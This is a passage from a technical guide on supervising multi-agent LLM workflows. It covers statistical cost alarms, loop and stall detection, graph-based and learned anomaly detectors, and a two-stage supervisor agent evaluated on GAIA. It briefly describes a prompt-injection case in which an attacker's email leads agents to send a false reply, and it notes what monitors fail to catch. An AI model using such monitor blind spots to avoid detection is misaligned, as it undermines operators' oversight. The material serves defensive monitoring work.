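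A log-normal distribution is usually a better model of agent costs. It means that the logarithm of the cost, rather than the cost itself, follows a bell curve. Most runs are then cheap and a few are very expensive. If m is the median cost and s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm (the log-standard deviation), then

average = m × e^(s²/2)

standard deviation = average × √(e^(s²) − 1).

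If run costs have a median of $0.20 and a log-standard deviation of 1, their average is $0.33 and their standard deviation is $0.43. The 3-standard-deviation rule then sets the threshold at $1.63, 8.1 times the median. About 1.8% of normal runs cost more than that, so the rule raises about 180 false alarms a day, roughly 13 times as many as it would if costs followed a bell curve.

Applying the rule to the logarithms of the costs changes the threshold to m × e^(3s) and brings false alarms back down to 13 or 14 a day. But it also raises the threshold to $4.02, or 20 times the median, so a faulty run that costs $3 no longer triggers an alarm.

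The logarithmic rule can also use the same band width for cheap and expensive tasks. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that the spread of costs grows almost in proportion to the average cost, so the spread stays about the same on a logarithmic scale. The rule is also less sensitive to a past fault left in the baseline. If one of the 10,000 baseline runs was a runaway that cost 1,000 times the median, it would raise the ordinary threshold from 8.1 to 32 times the median, but the logarithmic one only from 20.1 to 20.2.

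The usefulness of either rule depends on the mix of tasks. The log-standard deviations below are estimated from the published ratios, assuming log-normal costs.

| Costs being compared | Log-standard deviation | Ordinary rule: threshold ÷ median | Ordinary rule: false alarms per 10,000 | Logarithmic rule: threshold ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical repeats of one coding task (Bai and colleagues; Trivedi and Schmitt) | 0.3 | 2.0 | 100 | 2.5 |
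| The example above | 1.0 | 8.1 | 180 | 20 |
| Separate requests (Zhu and colleagues) | 1.5 | 30 | 117 | 90 |
| Whole sessions (Zhu and colleagues) | 2.4 | 968 | 21 | 1,339 |

For whole sessions, the false alarms drop only because the threshold is so high. The median session costs $0.61, but the ordinary rule would not trigger until a session cost about $590, and the logarithmic rule would not trigger until about $817, so neither is much use for catching a runaway session early.

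Setting a separate baseline for each type of task helps more than refining the formula. If the log costs of a workflow's invoice checks have a standard deviation of 0.5, their logarithmic threshold falls to 4.5 times the median with no increase in the false-alarm rate. With too many groups, however, each has too little history. A group with 20 runs a day collects only 280 in two weeks, too few to estimate the cost that one run in a thousand exceeds.

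### Forecasting the cost while a run continues

A fixed cost threshold triggers an alarm only after the money has been spent. A supervisor can raise the alarm earlier by forecasting the final cost while the run is still in progress.

Asking the agent for that estimate works poorly. Bai and colleagues had models inspect a task and predict their own token use before starting. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship), and the models consistently guessed too low. Thresholds based on those guesses would raise many false alarms.

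*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate statistical program on completed runs. The program updates its forecast after every model call without calling a language model. The forecast accounts for the growing context. If one stretch of a run adds g tokens to the context and the next stretch makes n calls, those calls send n × g extra tokens. For example, an agent that opens a 20,000-token file with 15 calls still to make will send 300,000 more input tokens, unless the history is trimmed.

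With GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, forecasts made before a run were off by 144,000 tokens on average, compared with 179,000 for guessing the historical median. Forecasts of the remaining tokens, updated as calls finished, were off by 80,000 on average, compared with 130,000 for the median. In a replay of recorded runs, a budget policy based on the forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget, and the same share of runs finished.

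That is a useful gain, but a replay can't show how agents would react to a live limit. The forecast ranges were also too narrow at the start of a task. They contained 82% of outcomes instead of the intended 90%, so an alarm at the upper edge would probably go off more often than planned. The method covers agents that work in sequence, and fan-out to parallel agents could make its estimate of the remaining calls inaccurate.

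### Totals over time

AWS applies its 2- and 3-standard-deviation bands to metrics collected over time, not to individual runs. This reduces the log-normal problem because cheap and expensive runs partly cancel out when a metric combines them. For example, in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), three complete passes over 427 problems cost an average of $969.80 each, with a standard deviation of 9.2% of the mean, though three passes are too few to measure the spread precisely.

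In the example with 10,000 runs a day, the daily total averages about $3,300. If the runs are independent and their number stays constant, the total has a standard deviation of $43 and its distribution is close to a bell curve. A threshold of 3 standard deviations is only $130 above the average. Five-minute totals contain about 35 runs each, so their distribution is still lopsided. With the same 3-standard-deviation rule, they would produce roughly two or three false alarms a day, compared with one every two or three days if they followed a bell curve.

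A daily total can hide a fault in a single run. A $20 run costs 100 times the median but adds only 0.6% to the total, so it won't trigger the alarm. Real totals also rise and fall with demand, which widens the band further. A supervisor therefore needs a threshold for single runs as well as one for totals.

The same distinction affects AWS's multiples. Applied to individual runs in this example, a threshold of "2 times the historical average" would flag about 1,160 of the 10,000 normal runs, and five times the average would flag about 175. Applied to the daily total, the 2-times threshold allows $3,300 of waste before the alarm goes off. The multiples are of little use until the builder has decided which average to apply them to and tested them on past data.

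### Catching slow rises

A small, lasting increase can cost more than a spike without ever crossing a threshold. The CUSUM method (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, catches such increases by adding up small excesses until they become significant. For each new value x, the program calculates

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + x − μ − k).

Here μ is the expected value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a limit, h. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a run of cheap days can't offset a later rise.

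Suppose the cost per completed task, measured daily, averages $0.40 with a standard deviation of $0.02. A common choice is to set k at half a standard deviation ($0.01) and h at five standard deviations ($0.10). On day 5, a change to the agents' instructions raises the average cost to $0.43.

| Day | Cost per completed task | Excess over $0.41 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.41 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
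| 2 | $0.39 | −$0.02 | $0.00 |
| 3 | $0.42 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| 4 | $0.40 | −$0.01 | $0.00 |
| 5 | $0.43 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| 6 | $0.42 | $0.01 | $0.03 |
| 7 | $0.44 | $0.03 | $0.06 |
| 8 | $0.43 | $0.02 | $0.08 |
| 9 | $0.42 | $0.01 | $0.09 |
| 10 | $0.44 | $0.03 | $0.12: alarm |

No day exceeds even the 2-standard-deviation warning level of $0.44, but the sum passes its limit on the sixth day of the increase. At 10,000 completed tasks a day, the extra three cents per task cost $300 a day, or $1,800 by the time the alarm goes off.

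The statistics company SAS explains that users typically choose h and k to make the average wait long before a false alarm and short between a real change and its alarm. If daily values are independent and follow a bell curve, standard tables give an average of about 930 days before a false alarm and 6 days to catch the increase, using this example's settings. A plain 3-standard-deviation rule would take about 15 days to catch the same increase.

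Agent costs won't match those figures exactly. Costs on neighbouring days tend to move together, which causes more false alarms, and a single huge day can push the sum over its limit. Taking logarithms of the costs or capping each day's contribution reduces the second problem.

The expected value also has to stay fixed until someone approves a new one. The bands in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, adapt to trends, so a slow rise could become part of the expected range. AWS recommends its billing-level anomaly detection as a backstop for gradual increases that don't show up in operational metrics.

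### Alarms tied to a budget

A burn-rate alert warns that a budget is likely to run out early, whereas the methods so far detect unusual spending. It comes from site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running large services. A team sets an "error budget", the number of failures it will tolerate over a period such as 30 days. The burn rate is how fast failures use up that budget, relative to the steady pace that would use it up exactly at the end of the period. According to Google Cloud, a service will miss its target if its burn rate stays above 1.

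Using the method for money is an adaptation. A budget of $3,000 for 30 days allows $4.17 an hour at an even pace. A burn rate of 14.4 means spending $60 an hour, which uses 2% of the budget in one hour. The table converts the alert settings in Google's *Alerting on SLOs* into dollars. (An SLO, or service-level objective, is a reliability target.)

| Budget used | Over | Burn rate | Spending per hour | Shorter check | Response |
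|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% ($60) | 1 hour | 14.4 | $60 | 5 minutes | Alert someone at once |
| 5% ($150) | 6 hours | 6 | $25 | 30 minutes | Alert someone at once |
| 10% ($300) | 24 hours | 3 | $12.50 | 2 hours | Open a ticket |
| 10% ($300) | 3 days | 1 | $4.17 | 6 hours | Open a ticket |

An alert goes off only when the burn rate exceeds its limit over both the long period and the shorter one. Checking the shorter period confirms that the spending is continuing and clears the first alert about five minutes after the spending stops instead of an hour later.

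A high burn rate triggers the alert well before the hour is up. At the rate of the earlier Bedrock theft, $14,000 in a day, spending would reach $60 in about six minutes. But this works only if the cost estimates come from a record that updates quickly and includes the thief's calls.

Google advises against reducing false alarms by requiring the rate to stay high for a set time without a break, because every brief return to normal resets the timer. In its example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, and an alert that requires ten continuous minutes of failure never goes off. A cost alert with the same kind of requirement could miss an agent that spends in bursts, with pauses between retries.

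Google's settings need changes to work for spending. A reliability team hopes to leave most of its error budget unused, but a workflow may be expected to spend its whole budget. Such a workflow has a normal burn rate of 1, so the three-day alert would go off whenever spending ran slightly ahead of plan. Raising that limit to 1.5, or $450 in three days, would allow for small overruns.

A nightly batch that spends its $100 daily allowance in one hour has a burn rate of 24 during that hour, and the alert would wake someone every night. Comparing spending with the amount planned for that hour works better. Google describes a related problem in services with little traffic, where one failed request out of ten in an hour can trigger an alert. Similarly, in a workflow with a few expensive runs, one legitimate $70 run could trigger the one-hour alert.

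Error rates also have a ceiling that spending lacks. A service can't fail more than 100% of its requests, so with a 99.9% reliability target its burn rate can't exceed 1,000. The accounting agent that spent about $50,000 in an hour would have had a burn rate of 12,000 against this budget. It would have used up the $3,000 in less than four minutes, probably before anyone could respond to an alert.

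## Detecting loops, stalls and abnormal communication between agents

A supervisor can detect a fault from an agent's behaviour before spending is high enough to trigger a cost alarm. If each call by the accounting agent in Mandiant's report was one attempt at the same correction, a supervisor that stopped the agent after ten failures would have ended the loop in under three seconds, with about $33 spent.

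The table lists the main behavioural signals. The numbers in the rules are illustrative.

| Signal | Rule | Fault it catches | Normal activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | Same tool and same arguments three times in the last ten calls | Simple loop | Checking whether a long job has finished |
| Near-repeated messages | Similarity to the sender's previous message above a limit, twice running | Loop with changed wording | Asking the same question about ten companies |
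| No progress | No change in a progress measure for several steps | Agent that is busy but stuck | Reading many documents before finding a figure |
| Errors and retries | Same error three times running, or an unusual share of failed calls | Broken tool, retry storm | A coding agent running failing tests while it fixes a bug |
| Handoffs back and forth | Same piece of work returns to an agent more than three times | Two agents that each expect the other to do it | A writer and a reviewer improving a draft |
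| Message rate | Messages per run far above or below the baseline | Fan-out, or an agent that has stopped responding | An unusually large or small task |
| Unforeseen contact | A message or call between parts that the design doesn't connect | Misdirected or hijacked agent | A new feature, or a backup agent stepping in |

The fingerprints described earlier are enough to find identical calls. The supervisor should remove timestamps and request numbers before computing each fingerprint, since a single changed digit produces a different one. The rule covers the last ten calls because an agent that alternates between two tools never makes the same call twice in a row. The CNCF post recommends blocking identical consecutive calls before they run, but that would break an agent that checks on a long job every minute. That agent needs an exception for the tool it uses to check, with a limit on how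 long it may keep checking.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests watching for the same error message in several consecutive steps. If 5% of calls fail at random, the chance that three given calls in a row all fail is about 1 in 8,000, so a workflow that makes 10,000 calls a day would raise roughly one false alarm a day. But real failures tend to cluster. During a provider's outage, every agent that uses the provider will trigger the rule, and the supervisor should combine those alerts into one. An error counter misses other faults besides loops. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, many kinds of faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal.

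Counting repeated actions can miss a stalled workflow, because a stalled workflow may make no calls. The simplest way to detect a stall is to compare the time since an agent's last recorded step with the usual time between its steps. An agent waiting for a person's approval can also look stalled by this measure, so the record should mark when an agent is waiting for approval. Two agents that are each waiting for the other's reply will never resume. The supervisor can detect this deadlock by recording which agent is waiting for which and checking whether the chain leads back to the agent where it started.

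AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends tracking message rates, response times, error rates for each pair of agents, how often each workflow runs, and changes in which agents communicate. It advises collecting a baseline first but suggests no starting thresholds. Totals are as misleading here as they are for spending. If 1,000 runs an hour exchange 12 messages each, and two agents in one run send each other 600 extra messages, the hourly total rises by only 5%, while the count for that run is about 50 times normal.

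### A loop with no identical messages

Suppose the extraction agent in the competitor report has filled seven of the eight fields in its table and lacks only the revenue of a company called Acme. It asks the search agent for the figure, and the search agent asks which document contains it. The extraction agent doesn't have that information, so it rewords its request, and the search agent rewords its question too. The table below lists the extraction agent's requests, with invented similarity scores.

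| Request | Wording | Identical to an earlier request? | Similarity to previous request | Fields filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Please send Acme's 2025 revenue | No | | 7 of 8 |
| 2 | I need the revenue figure for Acme in 2025 | No | 0.91 | 7 of 8 |
| 3 | How much revenue did Acme report for 2025? | No | 0.93 | 7 of 8 |
| 4 | Can you find Acme's revenue for last year? | No | 0.88 | 7 of 8 |

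A test for identical calls would never go off, however long this continued. To measure similarity, the supervisor uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors v and w is

(v · w) ÷ (length of v × length of w).

A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score much lower. A rule requiring two consecutive scores above 0.85 raises the alarm at request 3. A progress rule allowing three requests without a new field raises it at request 4.

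The similarity rule would also flag useful work. If the agent had found the 2025 figure and then asked for 2024 and 2023, its requests would differ by only one digit and might score 0.97. With the limit raised to 0.95, the rule would miss the loop and still flag these legitimate requests, so no single limit would catch the loop without flagging them too.

The progress rule handles that case correctly, because each answer fills another field. But it would raise a false alarm if the revenue figure were in the last of twelve documents and the agent had to read them all. The rule also needs a measure that suits the task, such as fields filled or tests passed, and many tasks have none. To label stuck agents, *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) prompts a language model to judge whether the agent has gone several steps without meaningful progress. The progress rule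 would also miss an invented revenue figure, because it would count the eighth field as filled.

Requiring both signals would remove both false alarms in this example, because the requests for other years bring in new figures and the agent reading twelve documents isn't repeating a request. The invented figure would still go undetected.

Repetition sometimes means the work is finished. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) measures how much the meaning of each draft differs from that of the previous one. In one recorded run, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, and the program ended the loop after two consecutive values below 0.06. When drafts stop changing like this, keeping the draft and moving on is better than reporting a fault.

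### How well repetition tests work

George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tried several such tests on 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant with three agents. The researchers varied the users' questions and the agents' instructions without injecting faults, and 57 runs developed harmful cycles. Some counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall (the share of real faults that a test finds).

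| Test | Cycles found, out of 57 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually frequent calls from one step to another | 25 | 525 | 0.05 |
| Repeated sequences of steps | 50 | about 115 | 0.30 |
| Similar outputs | 52 | 267 | 0.16 |
| Repeated sequences, then similar outputs | 49 | about 30 | 0.62 |

For each run, the sequence test counts every sequence of three or more consecutive steps, regardless of what the steps contain, and calculates the average count, μ, and the standard deviation, σ. It flags the run if any sequence occurs more than μ + 0.5σ times. In a short run, a single repeated sequence is enough to trigger an alarm. Suppose an agent compares two companies in eight steps: search, open, summarise, save, search, open, summarise, write. Of the run's 20 different sequences, 19 occur once and "search, open, summarise" occurs twice. The average is 1.05 and the standard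 deviation 0.22, so the limit is 1.16 and the test flags the run.

The similarity test had a different weakness: it could mistake fetching share prices for several companies for a loop, because two companies' price histories have similar embeddings even when the numbers differ substantially. Running the similarity test only on runs that the sequence test had flagged removed most of the false alarms, but it also missed one cycle that had previously been detected. It also saved computation, because comparing every pair of outputs in a 100-step run takes 4,950 comparisons.

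The combined test is a reasonable starting point, but these figures probably overstate how well it works, because George and colleagues report the thresholds that scored best on the same runs and tested only one application.

Builders can also find some loops in the code before a workflow runs. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 repositories of agent code for loops that could keep making costly calls with no effective limit. Their program reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. One project kept calling the model as long as each response contained another web search request. The scan can't find loops like the revenue exchange, where the fault is in the meaning of the messages, so the supervisor still has to look for those while the agents work.

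### The workflow as a graph

*SentinelAgent* represents a workflow as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools and whose links are messages and tool calls, each with a direction and a time. The supervisor builds one graph from the design, showing every permitted link, and a second from the trace as the run proceeds. Here is how the two might compare in a faulty run of the competitor report.

| Link | In the design? | Uses in a normal run | Uses in this run |
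|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator → search agent | Yes | 1–3 | 1 |
| Extraction agent → search agent | Yes | 0–2 | 9 |
| Search agent → extraction agent | Yes | 0–2 | 9 |
| Search agent → email tool | No | 0 | 1 |

The two links with nine uses are abnormal only compared with the baseline, but the call to the email tool is abnormal whatever the baseline, because the design doesn't allow it. When someone adds a feature to the workflow, the new links will set off alarms unless that person updates the design graph at the same time.

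Besides links, a supervisor can check single nodes and whole paths. A node check compares one agent's behaviour with its role, for instance to see whether a summarising agent has started to run code. A path check looks for a chain of steps that is dangerous as a whole, even if the design permits each link. For example, text from an unknown web page might reach an agent with access to customer records and then a tool that sends email.

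The path a message takes between agents often isn't enough to identify an attack. *SentinelAgent* describes an email assistant in which an attacker's message tricks the agents into sending a false reply. The message passes through the listener, classifier, responder and sender, the same route as a legitimate automatic reply, so the system had to examine the content and the tool's arguments to tell them apart. Treating every unfamiliar path as an attack raises too many false alarms. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns normal call sequences from past runs, but agents can complete the same task by calling tools in different orders, so it looks for short sequences that stay the same across runs.

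*SentinelAgent* reports detections in two case studies, one of the email assistant and one of Microsoft's general-purpose Magentic-One system. Its developers created the attacks and give no detection or false-alarm rates, so the studies show that the method can work but not how often it does.

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written rules with a learned detector. Each node in its graph is one step, and the links record order, delegation and data flow. A trained program converts each graph into a vector and measures its distance from the nearest of several typical patterns of normal work. The builder sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate. At 1%, the threshold is the distance that 99% of the normal training runs stay within. The program can recalculate the distance after every step, without waiting for the run to end.

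Zhang and colleagues trained Skynet only on normal runs from one dataset and tested it on three others, which cover deliberate attacks as well as ordinary failures. They report high recall and a false-alarm rate below 1%. At 10,000 runs a day, that could still mean up to 100 false alarms. The result is good evidence that Skynet works on new workflows only if the normal test runs also come from workflows it wasn't trained on. Otherwise, a detector could score well by telling the datasets apart.

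More elaborate graph methods aren't necessarily better. *GRADE* (2026) found that graph neural networks did worse on agent runs than a few simple features of the graph. It also points out that a trace shows only which agent acted and how control moved. To follow a false figure from one agent to the next, a supervisor has to infer which steps relied on it.

### Detectors that learn from past runs

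A detector can use a list of measurements for each run instead of a graph. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) calculated 16 measurements, including tokens, response times and the numbers of tool calls and steps, for 4,275 runs of a stock-market assistant and 894 runs of a research and writing assistant. As in George and colleagues' study, the faults arose naturally, under varied questions, instructions and models.

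A method trained on both normal and faulty runs correctly classified 98% of the stock-market test runs and 95% of the writing-assistant test runs. A second method, trained only on normal runs, correctly classified 96% and 90%. The second result matters more in practice because a new workflow has plenty of normal runs and few known faults.

Both results are less impressive than they look. Pathak and colleagues counted a run as having a cycle if any agent or tool ran more than once. By that rule, the competitor report's second web search would be a fault. Counts of tools, agents and steps influenced the detectors most, so the detectors could score well largely by relearning the labelling rule. The faults they missed were mostly short runs in which an agent took a wrong path without looping or causing an error.

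The test runs also came from the same two applications as the training runs, and well over half were faulty, which no working service would tolerate. (The stated numbers of normal and faulty stock-market runs add up to 4,725, not 4,275, probably because of a swapped digit.)

Detectors that look for repetition did worse when agents failed by giving up. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied single agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. Of 660 runs, 596 failed without any injected fault, mostly because the agent stopped before finishing. They scored each detector by how likely it was to rank a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

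| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Rare patterns in the graph | 0.619 |
| Cycle detection (sequences and similarity) | 0.670 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| The model's internal activations | 0.787 |

Counting steps beat both of the specialised methods, because an agent can give up without repeating anything. The step count's score still varied with the type of work, from 0.769 for airline customers to 0.585 for retail ones. Internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, gave the best score in the table, but companies that use a model through an API usually can't see them.

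*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison, with 25 detectors. Teams of agents solved generated escape-room puzzles, and the program that generated each puzzle also supplied the correct result of every action, which let the researchers label natural mistakes automatically. The full collection contains 5,200 traces from five models, and the detector tests used 17,180 actions, about a fifth of them wrong.

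The detectors depended heavily on labelled examples of faults, and their performance varied with the model behind the agents. A team that switches models should therefore retest its detector, even if the workflow stays the same. The detectors also had particular trouble with mistakes that started a chain of later errors, which are the most important ones to catch. Depending on the model, between 8% and 30% of the wrong actions occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved, so checking only final results would miss them.

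Detectors trained on artificial data can raise many false alarms. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data. A builder can get a more useful estimate by running a detector silently for a few weeks on the workflow it will watch and counting the alerts.

### Which failures leave a signature

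*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks into 14 types, grouped under specification, misalignment between agents, and verification. The table regroups the types by how easily the signals in this section can detect them. This regrouping is an interpretation of the paper's definitions and not part of its taxonomy.

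| Behavioural signature | Failure types |
|---|---|
| Usually clear | Repeating steps; not recognising when to stop; losing the conversation history; restarting the conversation |
| Sometimes, indirectly | Stepping outside a role; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; stopping too early; skipping verification |
| Usually none | Disobeying the task's requirements; acting against one's own stated reasoning; verifying incorrectly |

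Cemri and colleagues found that repeated steps made up 15.7% of failures, and that not recognising when to stop made up another 12.4%. Loop detection therefore addresses more than a quarter of the failures they found.

Indirect signatures can point to the wrong agent. In one example, an agent withheld information that a second agent needed to log in, so the second agent's logins repeatedly failed. An error counter would detect the failures but attribute them to the second agent. Skipped verification is easier to trace if the design includes a checking agent, because the graph of the run will lack the link to that agent.

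If the checking agent runs and approves a wrong answer, however, the run has the usual links, the usual number of messages and no errors, so finding the mistake requires reading the answer. Research on monitoring has paid less attention to this group of failures. For example, *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework that maps its test failures to the taxonomy, places few of them under verification.

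The taxonomy may also understate the invisible failures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that the taxonomy covers failures that surface as errors or unfinished tasks. If a team of coding agents repairs a bug and passes every test but leaves a security hole in the program, no error appears and the task looks finished.

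## Building a supervisor agent that judges flagged steps

A common design for a supervisor agent has two stages. Ordinary code checks every step against rules that take little compute, and a language model judges only the steps that the rules flag. A model that reads the task and the recent steps can often distinguish a stuck agent from one that has almost finished reading a long table page by page, which rules that count repeated actions can't do.

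### Why the model doesn't judge every step

In the earlier example, an agent that took 100 turns spent $15.55 on input tokens. A supervisor that rereads the whole history after every turn uses about as many input tokens as the agent, which roughly doubles the cost. The table shows the supervisor's input cost if it reads less text or reads less often.

| Text read at each check | Check after every turn | Check every eighth turn |
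|---|---|---|
| Whole history | $15.55 | $1.92 |
| 6,000 tokens of recent history | $1.20 | $0.14 |

Output tokens add to the cost, because a reasoning model may write thousands of them before it gives a verdict. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested current models as live supervisors. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the two best, averaged 5,906 output tokens per judgement. At the illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 100 such judgements cost $5.91 and 12 cost $0.71.

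False objections also accumulate over a run. If a model wrongly objects to 1% of healthy steps, judging all 60 steps of a healthy run gives it about a 45% chance of at least one false objection. Judging only seven of them lowers that chance to about 7%.

The drawback is that the model cannot catch faults that the rules miss. If the rules flag 90% of faulty runs and the model confirms 80% of those, the supervisor catches 72%. If the rules also flag 20% of healthy runs and the model wrongly confirms 5% of those, the supervisor intervenes in only 1% of healthy runs. The rules can therefore be fairly loose, since the model will discard most of their false alarms.

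Rules that trigger an action directly have to be much stricter. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a filter that learns typical sequences of steps from past runs and checks a trace in 0.006 milliseconds. At its strictest setting, the filter raised no false alarms on runs of a coding agent but caught only 11.3% of the failures. The paper recommends that setting for automatic resets, where a false alarm is harmful. If a supervisor used the same setting for its first stage, almost nine in ten failures would never reach the model.

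### Holding up a step or reading alongside

A supervisor can make an agent wait for its verdict, or it can read the trace while the agent keeps working. Waiting is the only way to prevent an irreversible action, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. But if each judgement takes five seconds, waiting at every step of a 60-step run adds five minutes.

A supervisor that judges steps while the agent keeps working adds no delay, but its warning may come too late. During a five-second judgement, the accounting agent in Mandiant's report would have made about 20 more calls and spent roughly $70. That is little compared with the roughly $50,000 it spent in total, so this approach is often good enough for spending that builds up gradually. Making the agent wait for a judgement makes more sense before it rents a large machine or sends customer data outside the company.

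A supervisor that reads logs while agents work can also help agents that aren't in trouble. In *LogAct* (2026), a coordinator and six sub-agents added type annotations to a large Python program, and an extra supervisor periodically read their logs and sent them messages. With the supervisor, the team finished 17% more files in the same time and used 41% fewer tokens, about half as many per file. Part of the saving came at the start, when every agent was struggling with the same build problems and the supervisor passed on fixes from one agent to the others. This was a single large task with a lot of shared set-up work, so other workflows may gain less.

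Some designs supervise a run only at its start or end. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes two in its comparisons: a planning agent that writes a plan before the first action, and a verification agent that decides whether to accept the final answer. Neither can interrupt a loop, because the planner finishes before the loop begins and the verifier doesn't start until the agent submits an answer.

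### One supervisor or several

A central supervisor can detect that three agents are running the same search, and it gives the operators a single set of rules to maintain. But it has to keep up with every agent. If 20 agents each finish a step every ten seconds and a judgement takes five seconds, judging every step means running an average of ten judgements at once. If the rules flag one step in ten and the supervisor judges only those, the average falls to one.

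A central supervisor may also see agents it can't control. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that receiving updates about a remote task doesn't give the receiver control over the remote agent. If the search agent runs on another company's server, the supervisor can tell the orchestrator to stop waiting, but the agent may keep working and adding charges.

If each agent has its own supervisor, the supervisor's prompt can be short and specific to that agent's role, and a supervisor crash leaves only one agent unwatched. But none of these supervisors would detect searches duplicated across agents. A reasonable compromise is to run the rules beside each agent and send flagged steps to one model that can read the whole trace.

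There is little evidence to settle the choice. *AgentSoV* (2026) studies where to place monitors when a team lacks the resources to watch everything, and says that no benchmark yet tests this for multi-agent systems. It also cites work by Kale and colleagues, which found that how a monitor collected its observations could matter more than the strength of its model.

### How SupervisorAgent selects steps

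SupervisorAgent is the best-documented example of the two-stage design. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built it as a single function that receives every step from every agent: the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, any error, and the observation (the text that came back). The function then checks four rules in order. These are the settings for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps of research or calculation and have one checkable answer:

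1. The step produced an error.
2. The number of steps so far is a multiple of 8.
3. The last five tool calls are identical.
4. The observation is longer than 3,000 characters.

The code stops at the first rule that matches. If none matches, the agent continues and the supervisor makes no model call. The paper's appendix adds a check before these four. When a sub-agent delivers its final report, the supervisor condenses it for the agent that assigned the work. The appendix also exempts some known tool errors that agents can handle themselves.

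Here is how the four rules would treat an invented run by the search agent.

| Step | Action | Length of observation | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web search | 1,200 characters | None |
| 2 | Open a page | 18,000 | Long observation |
| 3 | Database query fails | 400 | Error |
| 4–7 | Next page, four times | 2,500 each | None |
| 8 | Next page | 9,000 | Periodic check |
| 9 | Next page | 2,500 | Identical calls |

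Step 8 matches three of the rules, but only the periodic check takes effect. The model then reviews the agent's progress, and the agent receives the full 9,000-character page. From step 9 on, every "next page" call triggers the rule for identical calls again, because the last five calls are still the same. The periodic check still covers loops that this rule misses, such as alternating between two tools.

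### What the model sees and what it can do

For most flagged steps, the prompt contains the agent's name, the overall task, the agent's part of it, its recent actions with summaries of their results, and a summary of the latest step. After a periodic check or a run of identical calls, the code adds the trace of all the agents so the model can check whether another agent already has the answer.

Long observations get a different prompt, which contains only the text and rules for shortening it. The model should remove scripts and styling from web pages but keep names, numbers, dates and links. Lin and colleagues leave the task out of this prompt so that the model doesn't discard a detail because it looks irrelevant to the current question.

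The model returns a short analysis, one of four actions and any text the action needs, all in a fixed format. Ordinary code then carries out the action.

| Action | Effect | Available after |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The agent continues unchanged | Periodic check, identical calls |
| Give guidance | The code adds a hint to the end of the observation | Error, periodic check, identical calls |
| Correct the observation | The code replaces the observation and adds a note about the change | Error, long observation, sub-agent's report |
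| Run a verification | A separate agent with its own tools investigates a question, and the code adds its findings | Error |

SupervisorAgent's actions change only what an agent reads next. They don't stop a run, and they can't prevent a tool call because the function receives the step after the tool has returned. A workflow that can send emails or rent machines therefore needs another control that checks those tool calls before they run.

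The supervisor needs "approve" because the periodic check depends only on the step count. A healthy run of 60 steps triggers it seven times, and without "approve" the model would have to give seven unnecessary hints. In the prompt, a flag is "NOT a confirmation of a problem", and the model has to compare the work of letting the agent finish with the work of interrupting it and starting on a new path. If the agent is on page 10 of 13, it should usually continue, even if searching from the start would have been faster.

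The model has to intervene after an error. This works well for a broken tool call but poorly for a coding agent that runs failing tests while fixing a bug, unless the builder exempts those failures.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the process with a question about which meat a story on a dog-harness brand's website mentioned on 8 December 2022. Without the supervisor, one search agent paged down ten times and stopped, a second paged down seven times, and a third ran eight web searches, and the final answer was "Unable to determine". In the supervised run, the supervisor instructed the agent to stop paging and search for the date, approved its progress at the next check, and shortened its report from 47,902 characters to 1,438. This run produced the answer, bacon, with 43% fewer steps and over 70% fewer tokens.

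Better guidance about paging can't explain the whole difference in this example, because the unsupervised agents were searching the website of a different company, RC Pets, while the supervised agent was already on the right one, Ruffwear, when it received the hint.

### Results on GAIA

The main test used Smolagent, an open-source multi-agent framework, with GPT-4.1 for both the agents and the supervisor. The token counts include the supervisor's tokens. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

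| GAIA level | Tokens per task without supervisor | With supervisor | Change | Correct answers without supervisor | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 tasks) | 298,510 | 258,280 | −13.48% | 33 (62.26%) | 33 (62.26%) |
| 2 (86 tasks) | 619,590 | 404,960 | −34.64% | 46 (53.49%) | 44 (51.16%) |
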